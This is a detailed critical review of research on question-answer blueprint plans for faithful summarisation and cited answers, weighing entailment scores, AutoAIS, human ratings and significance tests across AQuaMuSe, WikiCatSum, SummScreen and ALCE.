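In Narayan and colleagues' evaluation, the baseline scored highest for informativeness on every dataset. This doesn't support their conclusion that blueprint models are "inherently more informative" than models without a plan. The baseline's lead was not statistically significant over the multi-task model, or over the iterative model on SummScreen, so at best some blueprint models were about as informative as the baseline.

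Some of the lost content may not matter, because the references include details that the source doesn't support, and a model that stops guessing at those details will answer fewer reference questions. The scores can't distinguish this from leaving out facts that the source does support.

Copying more of the source is a second easy way to make summaries more faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods meant to improve faithfulness did more than keep summaries closer to the source's wording. They built a control that shows how faithful a summariser is at each level of copying. Neither their baseline system nor the recent methods they tested consistently beat the control at the same level. Narayan and colleagues report how much new wording the reference summaries contain, but not how much their models' summaries contain. More copying could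 therefore explain part of the gains, most plausibly the small one on AQuaMuSe. It is a less likely explanation on SummScreen, where a line copied from the dialogue would seldom work as a sentence of plot summary.

### What human raters judged

The researchers also ran three studies with a few trained annotators, on 100 examples from each dataset. In the first, annotators saw three summaries at a time and chose the best based on fluency and how far the content deviated from the reference summary. With three options, an average system would win about 33% of its comparisons.

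| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan (baseline) | 49% | 35% | 42% |
| End-to-end | 39% | 40% | 26% |
| Multi-task | 39% | 37% | 39% |
| Iterative | 30% | 28% | 44% |

On AQuaMuSe, annotators preferred the baseline significantly more often than the iterative model, even though the iterative model scored higher on entailment. None of the differences on WikiCatSum were significant. On SummScreen, annotators preferred the iterative model most often, but its lead was significant only over the end-to-end model, not over the baseline. Narayan and colleagues think this suggests that the iterative model does better as inputs and outputs get longer. The WikiCatSum result doesn't fit that trend well, and two of the three datasets have references of almost the same length.

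The preferences don't measure whether a summary was faithful to its source. An annotator who sees only the reference will reward a model for reproducing the reference's unsupported details and may penalise it for including a correct detail from the source that the reference omits.

In the second study, annotators read the blueprints without the summaries, rated their coherence from 1 to 3, and marked question-answer pairs that added nothing new. The end-to-end model wrote the most coherent blueprints, scoring 2.83 on AQuaMuSe, close to the 2.85 for blueprints derived from the reference summaries. The iterative model scored 2.51 on AQuaMuSe and repeated itself much more, with a redundancy rate of 40% compared with 16% for the multi-task model. Its rate was also higher than the multi-task model's on WikiCatSum (31% compared with 6.3%) and SummScreen (81.7% compared with 33%).

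The training data also contributed to the repetition. The SummScreen blueprints derived from the references had a redundancy rate of 95.7%, higher than any model's. Narayan and colleagues describe the figure as a share of question-answer pairs, but that would leave only about one useful pair in an average blueprint of 28. It may instead be the share of blueprints with at least one redundant pair. Either way, the filters meant to remove repetition failed on this dataset. The researchers attribute this to questions that are worded differently but mean the same thing, which their software could not detect.

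In the third study, annotators checked the automatic grounding scores by hand. They marked which blueprint pairs were absent from the summary and which were contradicted by it. They also rated how much information the summary added beyond the blueprint, from 1 for none to 3 for a lot. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs absent, the percentage contradicted and the rating for added information.

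| Summaries | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 6.3 / 4.1 / 1.79 | 2.0 / 0.4 / 1.74 | 26.6 / 5.3 / 1.76 |
| Multi-task | 13.2 / 13.6 / 2.06 | 5.8 / 3.7 / 1.91 | 63.0 / 8.7 / 2.60 |
| Iterative | 5.0 / 2.5 / 1.77 | 2.8 / 2.9 / 1.90 | 12.0 / 2.8 / 1.53 |
| Human references | 3.6 / 2.4 / 1.88 | 1.6 / 1.8 / 2.02 | 4.5 / 3.9 / 1.39 |

The iterative model's summaries were the most grounded on AQuaMuSe and SummScreen, but the end-to-end model did better on all three measures on WikiCatSum, although Narayan and colleagues describe the iterative model as the most grounded on all three datasets. The multi-task model did worst almost everywhere, partly because the annotators compared its summaries with questions it generated only afterwards. When such a question contradicts the summary, the blueprint misdescribes the text, so readers can't rely on it as an explanation.

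The ratings for additions are the most relevant to hallucination. Every model added information that wasn't in its plan. The annotators recorded how much was added but didn't check whether the additions were true or supported.

None of the three studies asked anyone to compare a summary with its source. Narayan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect people to read a whole transcript before judging a summary, and AQuaMuSe sources are even longer. A small check would have been possible, like the one Grenander and colleagues later did on five stories. Without one, the claim in Narayan and colleagues' abstract that blueprint models are "more factual" rests on the entailment classifier, which measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

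### How far to trust the classifier

The classifier is T5-11B, trained further on Adversarial NLI, a collection of passage pairs that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. Sources are usually too long for it, so the probability E that a summary sentence sᵢ follows from the source D is the highest estimate for any part Dₖ of that source:

E(D, sᵢ) = max over k of E(Dₖ, sᵢ)

A sentence passes if this maximum is above 0.5.

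Taking the maximum can reject a true sentence if no single part contains all the evidence for it. For example, checking "The man found in the dumpster ate himself to death" might require one scene for the dumpster and a much later one for the cause of death. Taking the maximum can also accept a false sentence, because each part gives it another chance to pass. If the classifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of false sentence 2% of the time on any one part, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over 20 parts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

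To validate the classifier, Narayan and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings from *SummEval* (2020) and found a rank correlation of 0.774. *SummEval* contains summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles, but none of transcripts or collections of web pages. Experts gave 81.6% of these summaries full marks for consistency, so the data contain fairly few errors.

It also matters whether 0.774 describes single summaries or the average scores of the 16 models, which Narayan and colleagues don't specify. *TRUE* tested a classifier built in the same way on single *SummEval* summaries and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.805. This means that if someone picks a consistent and an inconsistent summary at random, the consistent one has the higher score about 80% of the time. With 81.6% of the summaries consistent, that corresponds to a rank correlation with a yes-or-no human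 verdict of

(0.805 − 0.5) · √(12 · 0.816 · 0.184) ≈ 0.41

The human ratings are graded, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 0.774 is a correlation between system averages. That kind of correlation is more relevant to the entailment table, which compares systems. But the 16 *SummEval* models include both systems that copy sentences and systems that write their own, and ranking such different systems is easier than separating variants of one model that are two points apart.

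The classifier may also be less reliable on long sources such as SummScreen transcripts. In *TRUE*, the three best measures, including this type of classifier, became less accurate once the source was longer than 200 tokens. The classifier still did fairly well on the longest group, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.825, but that group starts at around 500 tokens, and SummScreen transcripts are many times longer.

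More recently, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested the split-and-take-the-best approach on long documents. The study applied six widely used measures to summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. It compared each summary sentence with the most similar source passages and kept the best score. GPT-4o then rewrote the summaries in seven ways that should preserve their factual consistency, such as paraphrasing or splitting up complicated sentences. A reliable measure would give the same score before and after, but the scores from all six changed to some degree. The measures were also less reliable for dense claims that resemble many parts of the source, which are common in summaries of a whole plot.

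The Google classifier was not among the six, and an error that affects all models equally would not change their order. But the blueprint models also differ in how they write, which can affect their scores. Suppose a model reports four facts and the source supports three. If it puts them all in one sentence, that sentence should fail and the score is 0%. If it gives each fact its own sentence, the score is 75%. When Narayan and colleagues restricted the iterative model to one question-answer pair per sentence, its entailment scores rose on all three datasets, although nothing checked those pairs against the source. Simpler sentences may lead a model to invent less, but they also make the test easier to pass.

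*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) addresses both weaknesses. Its measure, InFusE, breaks summary sentences into shorter statements and varies how much source text it compares with each one. InFusE outperformed earlier entailment measures on a benchmark that includes long documents, meetings and collections of documents. Rescoring the 2022 summaries with it would show how much of the iterative model's lead comes from sentence length.

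The SummScreen scores are the hardest to interpret. The classifier rejects 79% of the best model's sentences. The model may have invented most of the plot, or the classifier may not be able to recognise narrated events in scattered dialogue. Entailment scores for the fans' own summaries would help distinguish these explanations, but Narayan and colleagues don't report any.

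## Removing or editing questions before the text is written

The model completes the blueprint before it starts the summary, so someone can correct the blueprint first. For example, the false claim that *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize was already in the blueprint. Narayan and colleagues automated this correction. The model predicts a blueprint, a program deletes the question-answer pairs whose questions the source cannot answer, and the model writes the summary from the remaining pairs.

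### How the deletion works

The method needs no retraining. A program can stop the decoder after the plan, change the plan, and let the decoder continue from the new version. If b is the original plan and b′ is the shortened one, the summary s now comes from p(s | b′, d) instead of p(s | b, d). The model still has the source d, so it can write the deleted claim anyway.

The end-to-end model writes its whole blueprint, the program removes the question-answer pairs that fail the check, and the model writes the whole summary from the remaining pairs. With the iterative model, the program checks the pairs before each sentence, so each new plan follows sentences that the model wrote from checked pairs. The multi-task model's plan has no questions, so the program deletes answers instead. A source can't support or contradict a bare answer such as "2007", so the program can only search the source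 for it or first get the question from the model's second run.

Narayan and colleagues delete whatever "cannot be answered based on the input" but don't name the program that decides. Huot and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, say the step removes pairs whose answer the input does not contain. These tests are different, because the Man Booker pair could pass a search for its answer, 2007, even if no text mentions the prize. That year probably occurs somewhere in a large collection of web texts about a novelist.

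### What deletion gained and what it cost

The table shows entailment scores before and after deletion.

| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 83.64 → 83.98 | 60.56 → 64.38 | 8.53 → 10.00 |
| Multi-task | 83.37 → 84.98 | 52.09 → 56.71 | 9.57 → 12.23 |
| Iterative | 84.77 → 85.50 | 64.37 → 66.56 | 20.84 → 24.12 |

Deletion raised all nine scores. On WikiCatSum, it brought the end-to-end model level with the unedited iterative model and moved the multi-task model from four points below the model without a plan to slightly above it (56.71 against 56.11). The gains on AQuaMuSe were small, probably because its summaries are largely copied text and their plans contain fewer errors to remove.

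Not all of the gains are statistically significant. Narayan and colleagues mark the scores in each column that do not differ significantly from the best, and these marks show that the iterative model's gain on WikiCatSum is significant. On SummScreen, the model's unedited score of 20.84 is not significantly below the best score of 24.80, so its smaller rise to 24.12 is probably not significant either. On AQuaMuSe, no score in the table differs significantly from the best.

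The generated text lost content as a result. The iterative model's ROUGE score on SummScreen fell from 29.86 to 28.10, and its informativeness from 7.55 to 6.43. The end-to-end model's ROUGE score fell from 39.78 to 37.35 on WikiCatSum and from 28.22 to 25.50 on SummScreen. Narayan and colleagues call the losses minor and expected, since the model now focuses on what it can reliably report.

Some of the drop in ROUGE may come from losing details that the source never supported. In the earlier FROST experiment, Narayan and colleagues deleted unsupported entities from entity chains. Deletion hardly changed ROUGE-1 when the reference summary used only entities from the article (45.08 to 44.97), but lowered it from 49.02 to 44.93 when the reference contained outside entities. The blueprint experiment has no such split, so we cannot tell from it how much supported content was lost.

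In the FROST study, human grades for faithfulness on the harder articles also rose after deletion, though not significantly. There are no such grades for blueprints, but annotators found that the iterative model added more unplanned information on SummScreen after deletion (1.89 out of 3, up from 1.53). The model seems to have filled some of the gaps itself, much as FROST replaced a deleted contract length with a "free transfer".

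### One question per sentence

The iterative model can plan several question-answer pairs for each sentence. Narayan and colleagues also restricted it to one pair per sentence, without checking whether the source could answer the question. Each table cell lists entailment, ROUGE and informativeness.

| Iterative model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.77 / 56.48 / 36.04 | 64.37 / 39.53 / 18.75 | 20.84 / 29.86 / 7.55 |
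| Unanswerable pairs deleted | 85.50 / 56.30 / 36.03 | 66.56 / 38.80 / 18.14 | 24.12 / 28.10 / 6.43 |
| One pair per sentence | 85.74 / 55.57 / 34.97 | 65.42 / 38.80 / 18.91 | 24.80 / 27.94 / 6.63 |

The entailment scores in the last two rows do not differ significantly on any dataset. Narayan and colleagues suggest that simplicity might be enough to reduce hallucination, at the expense of informativeness. Their results don't fully support the loss of informativeness, since the one-pair version scored lower than deletion on that measure for AQuaMuSe but slightly higher for the other two datasets.

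Simplicity could plausibly reduce hallucination, because models often hallucinate when they combine facts from several places in one sentence, and a single question-answer pair gives them less to combine. But shorter sentences also make the entailment test easier to pass, and the restricted model seems to write shorter sentences. When writing about the author Abraham Verghese, the unedited model put his birth in Ethiopia and his parents' origins in one sentence, while the restricted model used two.

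A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the source supports each claim with probability p, independently of the others, and a sentence with k claims passes only if all of them are supported. The expected score is then pᵏ. If p stays the same, the change in sentence length needed to explain a change in score is

k(new) / k(old) = ln(new score) / ln(old score)

For SummScreen, this ratio is ln 0.2480 / ln 0.2084 = 0.89, so reducing the number of claims per sentence by 11% would produce the whole gain, even if the share of unsupported claims stayed the same. A 7% reduction would be enough on AQuaMuSe, and 4% on WikiCatSum.

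The reduction in planned content was probably much larger, since blueprints derived from the WikiCatSum references have about two pairs per sentence. If the number of claims per sentence had halved, the formula would give a score of 80, far above the observed 65.42, so at least one assumption is wrong. The sentences may not have shortened in proportion to their plans. For example, the restricted model's sentence about Verghese's parents describes them as teachers from Kerala, though the plan for the unedited version of that fact mentions only India. Unsupported claims may also cluster in the same sentences, or the classifier may not reject every sentence that contains one.

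*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people are often lenient in this way. On two datasets with human labels for single sentences, the labels correlated better with the average verdict on a sentence's claims than with the verdict on its worst claim. If the Google classifier behaves similarly, it could pass a sentence with three supported claims and one unsupported one. Splitting that sentence into four, one for each claim, would then lower the score from 100% to 75%, so the same claims would score lower in shorter sentences.

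Other automatic scores do respond to things besides whether the source supports the text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. Several entailment-based and specially trained measures rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as they did when people corrected real errors. The test did not include the Google classifier.

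The same doubt applies to deletion. A plan with fewer pairs may also lead to simpler sentences, so some of the gain could come from the plan being shorter, regardless of which pairs the program removed. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would test this. Splitting the unedited summaries into simple sentences and scoring them again would show how much sentence length alone matters. Narayan and colleagues report neither test, so we can't tell from their data whether the one-pair model invented less, or whether the answerability check helped beyond making the plan simpler.

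### Editing by hand

A person can rewrite a pair instead of deleting it. Narayan and colleagues give an example, slightly condensed here, for the query "What is the difference between an Old English Bulldog and an English Bulldog?"

| | End-to-end model's version | After the user's edit |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | What breed existed but is no longer extinct? Old English Bulldogs | What breed existed but is now extinct? Old English Bulldogs |
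| Second pair | Which third breed was extinct by the end of the century? Bullenbeisser | What was the Old English Bulldog bred for? Fighting in public arenas |
| Summary | The breed "once existed but is no extinct"; three breeds had died out by the end of the 19th century | The breed is now extinct; people bred it for fighting in public arenas |

The first edit corrects an error inside a question, whereas automatic deletion would have removed the whole pair, including the useful part. The second edit adds a fact, and the user is responsible for checking that the source supports it. Neither summary answers the query, because neither describes the English Bulldog.

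Huot and colleagues built Text-Blueprint, a web demonstration of this kind of editing. A user types a query, and the system retrieves web pages and shows them next to a blueprint and a summary. With the end-to-end model, the user can switch individual question-answer pairs on or off and generate the summary again. The interface shows the iterative model's plan but has no such controls for it. Users can add their own questions only with the question-only model.

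For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the first question-answer pair in the plan was wrong, but its answer appeared in the retrieved pages. Huot and colleagues point out that simple automatic checks would probably have missed the error. When a user removed the pair, the error disappeared from the summary.

Their examples also show the limits of editing. A summary about the Statue of Liberty stated that Gustave Eiffel helped build the pedestal (he worked on the internal frame) and that Marshal Nicolas Luckner, who died in 1794, presented the statue in 1881. A user replaced the question about Eiffel with one about how the statue reached New York. The new summary no longer mentioned Eiffel or Luckner, but it kept 1881, though the presentation took place in 1884. Neither plan included a question about that date, so there was nothing in the plan to correct. The new summary also stated that the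 statue travelled to New York but did not explain how.

Users can also introduce problems. One asked whether the actress who plays Cersei Lannister in *Game of Thrones* had received any awards. The summary named no award but called her one of the "longest-running actors on television". Huot and colleagues describe no answerability check for questions that users add. In the FROST study, a model given an edited chain containing "Brent Crude" and "Unions" called the former head of BP "the former chief executive of the Unions".

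Huot and colleagues did not measure how human edits affect faithfulness, leaving that to future work. They expect manual editing to have more potential than automatic filtering, and cite earlier research in which control over a summariser increased users' trust when the topic was unfamiliar. But people who don't know a topic are less likely to notice a wrong question-answer pair.

### When the answerability check is wrong

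A false question-answer pair that passes the check will probably reach the summary, because the iterative model's summaries left out only a small share of the pairs that remained after deletion: 4.9% on AQuaMuSe, 3.6% on WikiCatSum and 14.2% on SummScreen. If the check rejects a good pair, the summary may lose a true statement, and the model may add unplanned content in its place.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several checkers on 115 difficult questions with accompanying texts. The checkers' error rates imply the following for 100 pairs, 70 of which the source can answer.

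| Checker | Answerable pairs kept | Unanswerable pairs kept | Answerable share of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Search for the answer's words | 53 | 4 | 93% |
| Entailment classifier from *TRUE* | 51 | 2 | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example | 65 | 2 | 97% |

All three methods remove most of the unanswerable pairs. They differ more in how many answerable pairs they also remove. The word search and the entailment classifier each remove about a quarter of them, while Gemini removes 5 of 70.

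These figures are optimistic for blueprints. The word search and the classifier were given the correct answer, whereas a blueprint contains only the model's guess. Gemini checked whether the question could be answered from the text, not whether a proposed answer was right. The pair "Who is the current mayor of London? Sadiq Khan" would pass both a word search and an answerability check against the Goldsmith article, because the article contains Khan's name and identifies Boris Johnson as mayor. A safer check would answer each question from the source and compare the result with the blueprint's answer.

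Checkers can also do worse on unfamiliar material. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) trained classifiers on the internal activations of two small open models. The classifiers caught about 87% of unanswerable questions from the dataset used in training, but the rate fell by 30% on average on other datasets. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues found that even the frontier models of the time were less than 50% accurate at deciding when to refuse a question because of flawed information in a set of several documents. WikiCatSum's large collections of web texts could present the same difficulty. One model in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* copies its questions from the input passages instead of generating them freely.

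## Blueprints that tie sentences to cited passages

*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, by Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, presents a system that includes the model that copies its questions from the input. Each sentence of the system's answers also cites a passage that should support it. A reader who doubts a sentence can check one passage instead of the whole source. Human raters can do the same, which makes it practical to check faithfulness directly. The 2022 study had no such check.

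The main dataset is again AQuaMuSe. The model receives a search query and ten web passages, sorted by relevance, and writes an answer with a passage number after each sentence. Fierro and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter LongT5 and the end-to-end design, in which the model writes the whole plan before any of the text, but they left the answers out of the blueprint and planned one question per sentence. Answers in the 2022 blueprints had to be names or noun phrases, while a question alone can lead to an explanation or a whole sentence. The disadvantage is that the plan specifies less. A checker can still test whether a passage answers a question, but it has no planned answer to compare with the passage.

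### Inventing questions or copying them

The **abstractive** model invents its questions. Two question generators, one trained on SQuAD and the other on Natural Questions, use the reference answers to write candidate questions for its training blueprints. Each generator writes ten questions for every sentence and ten more for the whole answer, so a three-sentence answer gets 80 candidates. For each sentence, the software keeps the candidate that shares the most words with it. This selection doesn't use the source passages, so the model can learn to plan details they don't support, as the 2022 models did.

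For the **extractive** model, the same generators write questions for each passage instead. The software keeps up to five per passage, preferring questions that share many words with the passage and few with each other. The model reads the passages with these questions attached. For each training blueprint, a classifier discards the questions that the reference answer does not answer, and the software then uses word overlap to choose one of the rest for each sentence. Each planned question therefore comes from a passage and has an answer in the reference, which should exclude many unsupported details.

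If x is the query, d₁ to dₙ are the passages and Qᵢ is the set of questions attached to passage dᵢ, the two models learn

abstractive: p(b, s | x, d₁, …, dₙ)

extractive: p(b, s | x, (d₁, Q₁), …, (dₙ, Qₙ))

The extractive model learns to copy questions from its input because every question in its training blueprints also occurs there, though it isn't constrained to copy. It is slower to run because each new query requires generating questions for every passage.

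Fierro and colleagues give an example about the pulmonary veins, condensed here.

| Sentence in the reference answer | Question selected | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| These veins carry oxygenated blood from the lungs to the heart | What are the veins called? | Passage 5 |
| The largest are the four main veins, two from each lung, which drain into the left atrium | Which part of the heart do they drain into? | Passage 1 |
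| They are part of the pulmonary circulation | Which circulation are they part of? | Passage 5 |

The second question doesn't cover the number of veins. Passage 5 also had a question about that, which passed the classifier, but the blueprint allows only one question per sentence.

### Citation labels and AutoAIS

The reference answers contain no citations, so Fierro and colleagues added them automatically. An entailment classifier, trained on Adversarial NLI like the one in the 2022 study, scored each reference sentence against each passage. The highest-scoring passage became that sentence's citation.

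They measured citation quality with AutoAIS. The last three letters stand for "attributable to identified sources", a standard for human raters. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, asked raters whether a short answer was understandable and whether the passage offered as evidence fully supported it. AutoAIS replaces the raters with an entailment classifier. For a long answer with m cited sentences, where Cᵢ is the set of passages that sentence sᵢ cites,

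AutoAIS = (number of sentences sᵢ that Cᵢ entails) / m

The ordinary entailment score measures whether the input passages support a sentence, regardless of which passages it cites. AutoAIS counts only support from the cited passages, so a sentence that the input supports still fails if it cites the wrong passage.

Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS and human ratings across systems, but a much weaker one for single answers. The systems were also easy to tell apart, since the share of answers that raters found attributable ranged from 26% to 66%. They warn against using AutoAIS to evaluate a system that also uses it as a component. When they used it to select passages, human ratings were lower than the AutoAIS scores would normally predict.

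In the citation experiment, the same classifier labelled the training citations and scored the results, which probably inflates the AutoAIS scores of all the models. This matters less for comparisons between the models, since they all learned from the same labels.

### The results on AQuaMuSe

All three models in the table write citations. The last column is the share of sentences that human raters judged fully supported by the cited passages.

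| Model | ROUGE-L | Entailment | AutoAIS | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 63.72 | 86.73 | 72.64 | 46.91% |
| Abstractive blueprint | 63.49 | 88.05 | 74.16 | 49.41% |
| Extractive blueprint | 72.98 | 88.01 | 74.35 | 58.28% |

Both blueprint models gained 1.3 to 1.7 points on entailment and AutoAIS, but Fierro and colleagues report no significance tests for these gains. AutoAIS rose about as much as entailment, which suggests that the plans hardly improved the models' choice of which passage to cite. Dividing AutoAIS by entailment gives a rough estimate of how often a supported sentence cites the right passage. This estimate is 83.8% without a plan, 84.2% with the abstractive blueprint and 84.5% with the extractive one.

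Training the models to cite made little difference to faithfulness. Models trained without citations had entailment scores of 87.20 with no plan, 87.88 with the abstractive blueprint and 87.92 with the extractive one. Adding citations lowered the score by half a point without a plan and raised it by less than 0.2 with either blueprint. Fierro and colleagues conclude that citing makes blueprint models more faithful, but differences this small are weak evidence for that.

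The models differ much more in human ratings than on AutoAIS. Raters judged 50 answers from each model, and the extractive model scored 11.4 points higher than the model without a plan, nearly seven times its lead on AutoAIS. It also scored 8.9 points higher than the abstractive model, compared with 0.2 on AutoAIS. Both leads in the human ratings are statistically significant. The abstractive model scored only 2.5 points higher than the model without a plan, and the published significance tests do not cover that difference. The human ratings therefore favour plans with questions copied from the passages, rather than question plans in general.

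Even this might not be an effect of planning. The extractive model read up to 50 attached questions that the other models did not see, and these may have helped it find the useful parts of the passages. Its ROUGE score was more than nine points above the others', which fits this explanation. The experiment could not separate the two effects because it did not include a model that read the same questions but wrote no plan.

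### Why the human gap is larger

AutoAIS accepted almost three quarters of the sentences, while raters fully accepted only about half. Suppose the classifier accepts a share t of the sentences that raters consider fully supported and a share f of the rest, and that these rates are the same for every model. If h is the share that raters accept, then

AutoAIS = t·h + f·(1 − h)

and an increase in h raises AutoAIS by t − f times as much. The results for the extractive model and the model without a plan give t − f = 1.71 / 11.37 = 0.15, with t about 0.81 and f about 0.66. Such a classifier would barely distinguish good citations from bad ones. That seems too pessimistic, since Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, found that a similar classifier agreed with human verdicts on whether citations supported a sentence 85.1% of the time.

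The 50 rated answers may instead be unusual. They are a small part of the 849 test examples, and the raters agreed only 69.87% of the time. Or the classifier may make different errors on different models. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five newer evaluators on 11 datasets and found that they relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers that closely matched the source's wording, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased.

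A bias like this would shrink the extractive model's lead, because that model copied the least. Fierro and colleagues counted the word sequences in each model's answers, from 3 to 80 words long, that did not occur in the passages. The extractive model had the most, while the model without a plan copied the longest stretches. The extractive model therefore did not win by copying, an explanation that the 2022 study had not ruled out for its own gains.

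A copied question can affect what an answer says, as in responses to a query about the difference between regular files and pipe files in Unix. The model without a plan wrote one sentence that barely explained the difference. The extractive model planned the copied question "named pipes occupy how much space in the file system?", which matches a passage about backup software. It then wrote that named pipes take up no space and cited that passage. But it also wrote that they can be created and destroyed like any other file, which went beyond the planned question.

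### Other citation formats and filtered plans

A question-based plan allows citations in places other than the end of each sentence. Fierro and colleagues tried several, and all scored much lower on AutoAIS than putting a passage number after each sentence. "Answerable" is the percentage of blueprint questions that the cited passages answer.

| Model and format | Answerable | AutoAIS |
|---|---|---|
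| Abstractive, passage number after each sentence | 92.27 | 74.16 |
| Abstractive, passage and question numbers after each sentence | 92.95 | 60.86 |
| Abstractive, passage number after each question in the plan | 93.67 | 61.49 |
| Extractive, passage number after each sentence | 97.97 | 74.35 |
| Extractive, no number, with the question's passage as the citation | 98.20 | 63.79 |

The last format would produce citations with no extra work, because the system already knows which passage each question came from. It probably fails because a passage can answer the question without supporting the rest of the sentence. In the pulmonary vein example, passage 1 might cover where the veins drain but not how many there are. Putting numbers in the plan causes a similar problem, because the model has to choose the passage before it writes the sentence. Neither explanation accounts for why the format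 with both kinds of number after the sentence did worst.

The extractive model also follows its plan less closely. Individual sentences answered 79.97% of its questions, compared with 93.64% for the abstractive model. The extractive model's plan is better supported (a higher u in the faithfulness formula), but less of the plan reaches the text.

Filtering the plan helped more than adding a plan did. When Fierro and colleagues deleted the abstractive model's unanswerable questions before it wrote the text, AutoAIS rose from 74.16 to 81.25 and entailment from 88.05 to 89.45, while ROUGE-L fell only from 63.49 to 63.12. By the same rough estimate, the share of supported sentences with the right citation rose from 84.2% to 90.8%. Each question corresponds to one sentence, so deleting a question probably removes a sentence that would have been hard to cite. Raters did not judge the filtered answers.

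### The transfer test on ALCE

Fierro and colleagues also tested the abstractive model on ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues built for answers with citations. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts nine studies that reused the benchmark. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions with several correct answers, ELI5 contains "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, and QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films an actress has appeared in.

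ALCE measures correctness and citation quality separately. Correctness is the share of expected content that the answer contains. For ASQA, the expected content is a set of short answers, which must appear word for word. For ELI5, it is a set of claims from the reference answer, which the new answer must entail. For QAMPARI, it is a list of items, and finding five is enough for full marks.

Citation quality is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. Recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages entail, counting sentences without citations as failures. Precision penalises superfluous citations and citations in unsupported sentences. A citation is superfluous if its passage does not support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. The table compares the correctness and F1 of the abstractive model with those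 of a prompted version of ChatGPT from March 2023. The F1 scores for ChatGPT are calculated from the recall and precision that Gao and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Correctness, ChatGPT | Correctness, blueprint | Citation F1, ChatGPT | Citation F1, blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 33.8 | 73.0 | 77.8 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 |
| Average | 24.4 | 17.3 | 48.1 | 49.8 |

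The blueprint model cited better than ChatGPT on ASQA and ELI5 but much worse on QAMPARI, where it wrote continuous text instead of a list. Its answers were less correct on all three datasets. It was not trained on these datasets, whereas ChatGPT's prompt included two worked examples.

A system can easily get high citation scores with uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues tested a trivial system that repeats the first two sentences of the top passage and cites it. Its citations were almost perfect, but its correctness was low. The blueprint model's results on ASQA and ELI5 tend toward the same pattern, and Fierro and colleagues do not report how much the model copied on ALCE.

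Human raters judged answers to 50 questions from ASQA and 50 from ELI5. They found that 88.11% of the blueprint model's sentences were fully supported, compared with 76.51% for ChatGPT and 43.97% for Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. The blueprint model's lead over both was significant.

The share of sentences judged to be supported depends heavily on the rating procedure. Gao and colleagues' raters judged 50.8% of ChatGPT's sentences on ELI5 to be supported. Fierro and colleagues took their ChatGPT answers from the same released set, but their raters accepted 75.76%. They counted only sentences with citations, so the earlier figure may be lower because it included sentences that cited nothing. The blueprint model's results are also puzzling, since raters accepted 88% of its sentences on unfamiliar datasets but only 49% on the one it was trained for. ALCE's passages are only 100 words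 long, which may make support easier to recognise.

### Separating the plan from the training

The ALCE comparison does not show that the plan improved the citations. Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned the blueprint model on thousands of answers with citations, while the other models worked only from prompts. The blueprint model also received ten passages, while ChatGPT received five. Fierro and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning explains the blueprint model's good citations. They already had a LongT5 trained to cite without a plan, but their ALCE results do not include it. They also left out the extractive model because they assumed that no question generator would be available for new data.

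Fine-tuning can also improve citation substantially without a question plan. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), it raised citation F1 on the ALCE measure from 22.5 to 50.5 for Llama 2 7B and from 44.7 to 50.6 for Llama 3 8B. Aly, Tang and colleagues found in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) that citation skills learned through fine-tuning transferred to unfamiliar datasets, so good transfer is not specific to blueprints.

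A fairer test gives the same model the same kind of prompt with and without a plan. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran this test on ASQA in *Citekit*. They prompted a model to write up to four sub-questions from the passages, then to answer them all with citations.

| Model | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no plan | 47.2 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, question plan | 68.5 | 71.3 | 40.8 |
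| GPT-4o, no plan | 59.5 | 61.3 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o, question plan | 68.5 | 83.0 | 41.2 |

These gains are large, and correctness does not fall. They are better evidence for planning than the ALCE comparison, though ASQA suits the method because its ambiguous questions divide easily into sub-questions. The published table may contain a copying error, since it lists exactly the same recall and average answer length (75.8 words) for both models with a plan.

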